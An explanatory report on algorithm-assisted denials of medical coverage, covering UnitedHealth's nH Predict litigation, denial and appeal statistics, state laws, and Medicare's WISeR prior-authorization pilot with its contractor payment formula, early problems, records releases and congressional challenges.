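Reviewers can avoid the problem with appeals by checking a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report. Doctors and billing experts examined about 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. They also examined a similar number of refused bills and concluded that 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own.

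With a sample of that size, the true figure for prior authorization is probably within about 4 percentage points of 13%. That range is far narrower than 9.6% to 97.6%, and it suggests that most denials followed Medicare's rules. But Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023, and 13% of those refusals would still be about 416,000.

The sample also helps explain why so many appeals succeed. If 13% of all denials are wrong and successful appeals correct 9.6 of those 13 percentage points, the other 3.4 would be spread over the 88% of denials that nobody appeals, so only about 4% of those would be wrong. This calculation is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years, but it fits the idea that patients and doctors mostly appeal when they have a strong case.

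The inspector general's findings do not measure nH Predict's effect at UnitedHealth, because the review sampled a week just before the company began using it. Repeating the review for nursing-home stays that insurers have ended since then would be one of the most useful things a regulator could do.

### Refusals before and after naviHealth

The strongest evidence for the plaintiffs is the rise in UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay. The rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to an October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage insurers by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, as quoted by Riebel and colleagues.

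nH Predict was not the only thing that changed. UnitedHealth handed the whole job of reviewing this care to naviHealth in July 2019, so patients got new reviewers, with new training and possibly new targets, at the same time as the new tool. It then bought the company. The pandemic began in 2020 and disrupted both hospitals and nursing homes, which may have changed who asked for care and how ill they were. The 2019 figure is not a clean starting point either if it covers the full year, since naviHealth was already at work for half of it.

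The Senate investigation also dealt mainly with prior authorization, but Lokken and several others lost coverage partway through a stay. A higher denial rate does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

Rehabilitation hospitals could provide a useful comparison, because naviHealth manages care there too but UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for those patients. If refusals had risen by 14 percentage points for nursing homes and by 13 for rehabilitation hospitals, the tool could account for little of the increase. A rise only for nursing homes would make the case against it much stronger. Elkins denied the plaintiffs' request for documents on rehabilitation hospitals' policies because they had given no evidence that facilities without the tool were relevant to their claims.

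### Hospital bills that insurers first refuse and later pay

A larger set of records shows what happens when the party appealing has staff to handle appeals. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, studied 234 million medical bills that hospitals and doctors submitted to insurers in 2019. The bills did not include nursing-home care. The table shows the share that insurers initially refused and the share they never paid, with each bill weighted by what traditional Medicare would have paid for the service. Commercial insurance is private coverage outside Medicare and Medicaid.

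| Type of bill | Medicare Advantage, first refused | Medicare Advantage, never paid | Commercial, first refused | Commercial, never paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 20.0% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 4.1% |
| Outpatient care | 16.5% | 6.0% | 12.6% | 5.9% |
| Professional services | 10.5% | 4.1% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Medicare Advantage insurers at first refused more bills of every type than commercial insurers did. In the end, they differed markedly from them only on hospital stays, where they left about twice as large a share unpaid. They eventually paid about 60% of what they had first refused. Many of these reversals may be routine corrections, since Weinreb and Landon counted any resubmitted bill as an appeal.

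At hospitals that treat many poor patients, insurers initially refused 18.3% of bills for hospital stays and never paid 6.6%, compared with 14.7% and 4.3% at other hospitals. The gap hardly changed when Weinreb and Landon adjusted for the mix of insurers. Hospitals with many poor patients may have fewer staff to prepare bills and contest refusals, or less power to negotiate terms, but they may also provide more care of doubtful value.

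The data do not include the reasons for refusals or whether software played a part. They also describe a different kind of harm. A hospital that loses such a dispute has usually already treated the patient, but when an insurer stops covering a nursing-home stay, the patient has to pay for the rest of it or leave.

### What the notices tell patients

When coverage is about to end, the nursing home must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Federal regulators control its contents, which include the date coverage stops and how to appeal. Patients can get as little as two days' warning, as Kell did.

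A second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, gives the reasons, but UnitedHealth says patients receive it only if they appeal. A nursing-home patient may therefore have to appeal before she gets a full explanation of the decision, whereas a refused borrower can get the lender's reasons without contesting the refusal.

UnitedHealth told Lokken that more days in the nursing home were "not medically necessary" and that someone had recommended a safe discharge plan. That explanation leaves out which of Medicare's conditions he had failed to meet. Kell says that she asked for the responsible doctor's name after each refusal and that the company would not give it.

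The two sides also disagree about whether patients see the predictions. UnitedHealth says nH Predict provides information to patients and families as well as to nursing homes. The plaintiffs allege that the company rarely shares the tool's reports, and that employees tell patients or doctors who ask for one that the information is proprietary.

Seeing the nH Predict report might not help a patient win her appeal, because an independent reviewer has to decide whether she still needs daily skilled care, and her medical records matter more to that decision than a forecast does. But many patients together could use their reports to show that coverage kept ending on the predicted day. An individual appeal cannot change how the insurer handles other cases, so withholding the reports mainly protects the insurer from a challenge to its general practice.

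### Rules on who may refuse care

Federal rules require a qualified professional to review refusals on medical grounds. Since January 2024, they have also required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules where these exist, and to consider each patient's own circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that insurers may use tools like nH Predict to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

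Some states have gone further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, leaves decisions about medical necessity to doctors and other licensed professionals. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review care from using an automated system to decide, wholly or partly, to refuse it. Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals individually since July 2026.

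These state laws probably do little for people like Lokken. The Medicare Act overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans except those on licensing and solvency, which is why Tunheim dismissed most of the Minnesota claims. State laws matter more to people with other private insurance. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has opened an investigation into UnitedHealth's refusals, using the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). The Medicare Act's override of state rules could limit that investigation too.

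Requiring a doctor to decide also achieves little if the doctor does not look at the case. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a suit in California over PxDx, a system that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags mismatches. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the patient's file in that time. A *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other members.

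A rule would be easier to enforce if insurers had to record how long each doctor spent on a file, what the software had recommended and how often the doctor disagreed. A regulator could then compare doctors' decisions with the software's recommendations across thousands of cases. These records would also help in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorization but is now testing automated review in a pilot called WISeR.

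## WISeR: automated review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has usually checked whether it covers a treatment only after the doctor bills for it. In January 2026 it began testing a different approach, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 medical services, and they earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay.

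The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud. These include steroid injections in the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some states, skin substitutes, which cover wounds that will not heal. The pilot excludes emergencies and anything that would be dangerous to delay. KFF estimated that the pilot would cover 207,500 people in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

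CMS assigned one contractor to each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

### From a doctor's request to an appeal

A doctor can ask for approval first or treat the patient and wait to see whether Medicare pays. If she asks first, she sends the patient's records to the contractor, directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare's bills. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the contractor should usually answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. The contractor applies Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR does not change.

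A clinician must review a request before the contractor refuses it. If the contractor refuses, it sends the doctor a letter explaining why in detail, with a copy to the patient. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition.

If the doctor treats the patient before the review, the regional company holds the doctor's bill while the contractor checks the records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, points out that this route delays the doctor's pay, though it may not delay treatment. A practice short of cash might start asking patients for deposits or stop offering the treatment.

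The right to appeal begins only when Medicare denies a bill, whereas Medicare Advantage members can appeal before treatment. To appeal after a request is refused, the doctor must provide the treatment anyway and submit a bill that Medicare will deny. The doctor must first give the patient a written notice of non-coverage, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient who cannot risk paying for a nerve stimulator herself therefore has no practical way to appeal and depends on her doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

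### What a contractor earns from one refusal

CMS pays the contractor nothing for approving a request. For a refusal, it pays

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*.

The benchmark, *B*, is the average amount Medicare has recently paid when patients in the area received that treatment. The discount, *d*, is the share of bills for the treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. It is there so that contractors don't earn money from savings that predate them. The quality multiplier, *q*, is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as the contractor's accuracy and speed.

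Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | $4,000 |
| After the 10% discount | $3,600 |
| Contractor's 25% share, with a top quality score | $900 |
| The same share with a middle score | $855 |
| The same share with the lowest score | $810 |
| If the doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or an appeal succeeds | $0 |

If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the contractor, CMS takes the money back. The contractor also bears the cost of reviewing all resubmissions but can earn only one payment from them. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules reward contractors for deciding correctly the first time.

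These safeguards work only if someone contests the refusal. If the patient gives up, the contractor earns the same $900 whether or not the treatment would have relieved her pain. Under the guide, a resubmission after 120 days also counts as a new request, so approving it does not cancel the contractor's payment for the original refusal.

The quality penalty is small enough that a contractor can still earn more by refusing requests wrongly. A contractor that correctly refuses 1,000 of these requests and has a top score earns $900,000. If it wrongly refuses another 100 and nobody contests them, it earns $990,000 with a top score, $940,500 with a middle score and $891,000 with the lowest score. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a contractor from the pilot, which would cost it far more than 10%, so the deterrent depends mainly on how often CMS audits refusals and how it responds to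 mistakes.

### Warning letters and early results

CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about delays, missing letters and patterns of refusals. The table draws on Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
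| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after CMS had extended the deadline by a month | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the faults were technical, had not affected clinical review, and followed a late start |
| Virtix, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None released |

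According to contractors' weekly figures obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Many requests took longer than three days, and one went unanswered for 83 days.

The 20,000 refusals do not represent 20,000 patients who needed care and lost it. A contractor can refuse a request because of a technical error or a missing document, and some patients may be counted more than once because doctors can resubmit requests. Virtix Health says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that most of its refusals happen because the documents do not yet fully meet Medicare's criteria. A patient whose request is refused over a missing document still has to wait.

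In Texas, Cohere approves about 62% of requests on first submission, and the figure rises to 84% after physician review. PYMNTS took these numbers from Washington Post Intelligence, which interviewed Cohere's chief medical officer. Out of every 100 requests, about 22 are approved only after physician review and 16 are not approved. It is unclear whether Cohere's doctors approve most of those 22 quickly or the patients' doctors have to send more evidence. The other 16 could include requests for wasteful treatments, mistaken refusals and requests that doctors abandoned.

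In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 92% of requests at least in part, but they review a much wider range of care than WISeR covers. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so even perfect reviewers would probably approve a smaller share of requests.

Some reports are more favourable. Humata says it received over 10,000 requests in Oklahoma by 1 April and answered them in one day on average. In the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, the association's president calls updates to the Texas process an encouraging sign for doctors who had been reluctant to use Cohere's portal.

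The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The hospitals reported that patients used to have the procedures within about two weeks, but approval alone was now taking four to eight weeks, and that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. Senator Cantwell's office published the results in a report critical of the pilot. The sample is small, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses these procedures. But CMS's own letters confirm long delays in other states, which makes the hospitals' account more credible.

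### The government's case

Traditional Medicare pays for each treatment a doctor provides, so a doctor who overtreats earns more. Skin substitutes are the most striking example. Medicare's spending on them rose 640% in two years, to $10 billion in 2024, according to *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*, a presentation by Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor. That implies spending of about $1.4 billion in 2022. Patients' needs are unlikely to have grown that fast.

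CMS also argues that refusing an unnecessary procedure can protect the patient from pain, bleeding and infection. An approval gives doctors some certainty in advance that Medicare will pay if they bill correctly. From July 2026, doctors could earn an exemption by submitting at least ten requests and having 90% of them approved, which would concentrate the reviews on doctors whose requests are refused more often.

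Before WISeR, Medicare had required advance approval for repeated ambulance journeys and certain hospital outpatient procedures, including implanted spinal stimulators. CMS's guide states that Medicare Advantage plans and other insurers have used similar technology to reduce waste, but it gives no figures. Experience in Medicare Advantage is mixed, since the inspector general found mistaken refusals there. A fall in spending would not be enough to show that waste had been reduced, because refusing useful treatment also saves money.

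### How much the software decides

In Oklahoma, the software can approve a request by itself. Humata describes approvals that take four to five minutes and involve no person, even to write the letter. The software sends all other requests to clinicians at Highmark, an insurer working with Humata, with a summary of the patient's records and a recommended decision.

A nurse reads the software's summary and can approve the request. If she thinks the request doesn't meet the criteria, she writes down why and sends it to a doctor, who reads her notes and the summary before making the final decision. Humata wants the software to cut clinicians' time on each request by more than half, partly by directing them to the criteria it flags as unmet.

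Formally, then, a doctor makes any decision to refuse care. But by the time the doctor sees a request, the software has marked it for denial and a nurse has also concluded that it should be denied. Bair argues that reviewers may come to depend on the software's output, so that it determines in practice which requests are approved. EFF also cites research showing that AI recommendations often sway people's decisions.

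Suppose the software sends 100 requests to clinicians, and 40 of those requests qualify for approval. Clinicians working from the records alone might recognise 36 of the 40. If the software's recommendation to refuse led them to recognise only 28, they would sign refusals for eight more eligible patients.

Nobody has published such a test on WISeR's reviewers. The effect could be small, as in the employment pilot, where caseworkers largely ignored the software's recommendations. But WISeR's reviewers have less reason to ignore their software, because it has organised the evidence for them and their employers expect them to work quickly.

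Humata's reported figure of 88% apparently means that its software approved 88% of the requests that deserved approval. If so, the other 12% could be approved only if a clinician disagreed with the software. Humata did not report how many of those requests clinicians approved, or how often the software approved a request it should have referred to a clinician.

Humata trains its software on past approvals and denials and compares the results with human reviewers' decisions. This is a sensible way to imitate reviewers, but it also copies their mistakes. Bair warns that a system trained on past insurer payments could disadvantage patients who had trouble getting care or whose doctors kept poorer records. The care-management score did much the same by predicting cost. Humata's clinicians check the software's criteria, which may catch some of these problems. Little is known about how the other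 five contractors built their systems.

### Delays and refusals that may have other causes

The rushed launch is the best-documented cause of harm. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. It told CMS it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

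Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained in March of long waits. One described patients "crying in pain" while their procedures were on hold, and another had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number. If Innovaccer was still approving everything, those delays came from the system's failure to deliver answers, not from a harsh algorithm or the reward for refusals. In Arizona, some doctors won approval but then had their bills refused because Medicare had not yet issued the required tracking number.

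Problems like these should fade as contractors fix their systems, but the burden of asking for permission will remain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every few months for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later, spending ten hours on the road in total. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

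The contractor in Curry's state reports an average response time of one day. A faster decision would have done little to prevent the extra trips, which resulted from the new requirement and its paperwork. A human reviewer would have needed the same evidence. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) also aims much of her criticism at these administrative barriers.

The payment formula gives contractors a motive to refuse too much, but there is little evidence that they have acted on it. All six work under the same 25% rate, yet Cohere eventually approves 84% of requests while Virtix refused more than half in its first three months, so the formula alone cannot explain the difference. Virtix may have stricter software or reviewers, or doctors in Washington may have sent weaker requests or less complete records. The incentive could still be raising refusals at all six contractors,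 and comparing them would not show it.

### What the public-records lawsuit released

WISeR's coverage criteria and payment method are public, but patients and their doctors cannot inspect its software. CMS's list of what a refusal letter must contain does not include whether software recommended the refusal. A doctor may therefore learn which piece of evidence was missing without learning that a program had failed to find it.

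EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain the companies' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits of the pilot. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages, including the agreements with all six contractors, weekly status reports, doctors' complaints and the guide to the quality scores. In October, it released more than 800 further pages, including CMS's warning letters and the replies (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*).

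The records also contain a June 2025 planning document that discusses adding care that is more urgent in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, as well as drugs without public coverage criteria. CMS has defended the present list partly by saying that every service on it has published criteria, so adding those drugs would remove one of the pilot's main protections against opaque decisions.

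After both releases, outsiders know much more about how CMS managed the contractors than about how the software reaches a recommendation. EFF said in September that important questions about the AI systems remained, and CMS was still producing records. Democrats in Congress had asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

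### Data that would allow a verdict

Bair proposes that CMS require each contractor to disclose whether its software sorts requests, recommends decisions or makes them. Each refusal would also come with a record of the exact rule the patient failed to meet and whether the problem was missing paperwork, a lack of medical need or a treatment the patient had not tried first. Researchers could then count how many refusals were about paperwork and check whether some groups of patients received more of them.

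CMS could find out how many refusals are wrong by commissioning a random-sample review like the inspector general's. Other comparisons would help identify the cause.

| Possible cause | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Software | Clinicians' decisions on the same requests, with and without the software's recommendation |
| Payment incentive | Refusals of the same treatment by WISeR contractors and by Medicare's regional companies, which CMS pays for the cost of their reviews |
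| Rushed launch | Delays and refusals month by month, before and after each contractor's systems worked properly |
| Prior authorization itself | Patients' health and access to treatment in the six states and in similar states without the pilot, before and after January 2026 |

CMS chose the six states partly so it could compare them with other states, which makes the last of these comparisons feasible. But if fewer people in Oklahoma have spinal injections, Medicare's billing records will show the savings and not whether the people who went without are in more pain. Bair therefore wants CMS to measure pain, mobility and quality of life too. CMS should also record how long doctors wait for payment and whether they stop offering the treatments, because patients can lose access without anyone refusing a request.

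### WISeR's future in Congress

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR's founding document to lawmakers before it took effect. The office said the document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. That month Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal the pilot, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against considering the resolution.

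Opposition has come from Republicans as well as Democrats. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

WISeR was still operating in early December 2026. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, and lawmakers could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot. Senators were still negotiating their own health-spending proposal in mid-November, according to AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.
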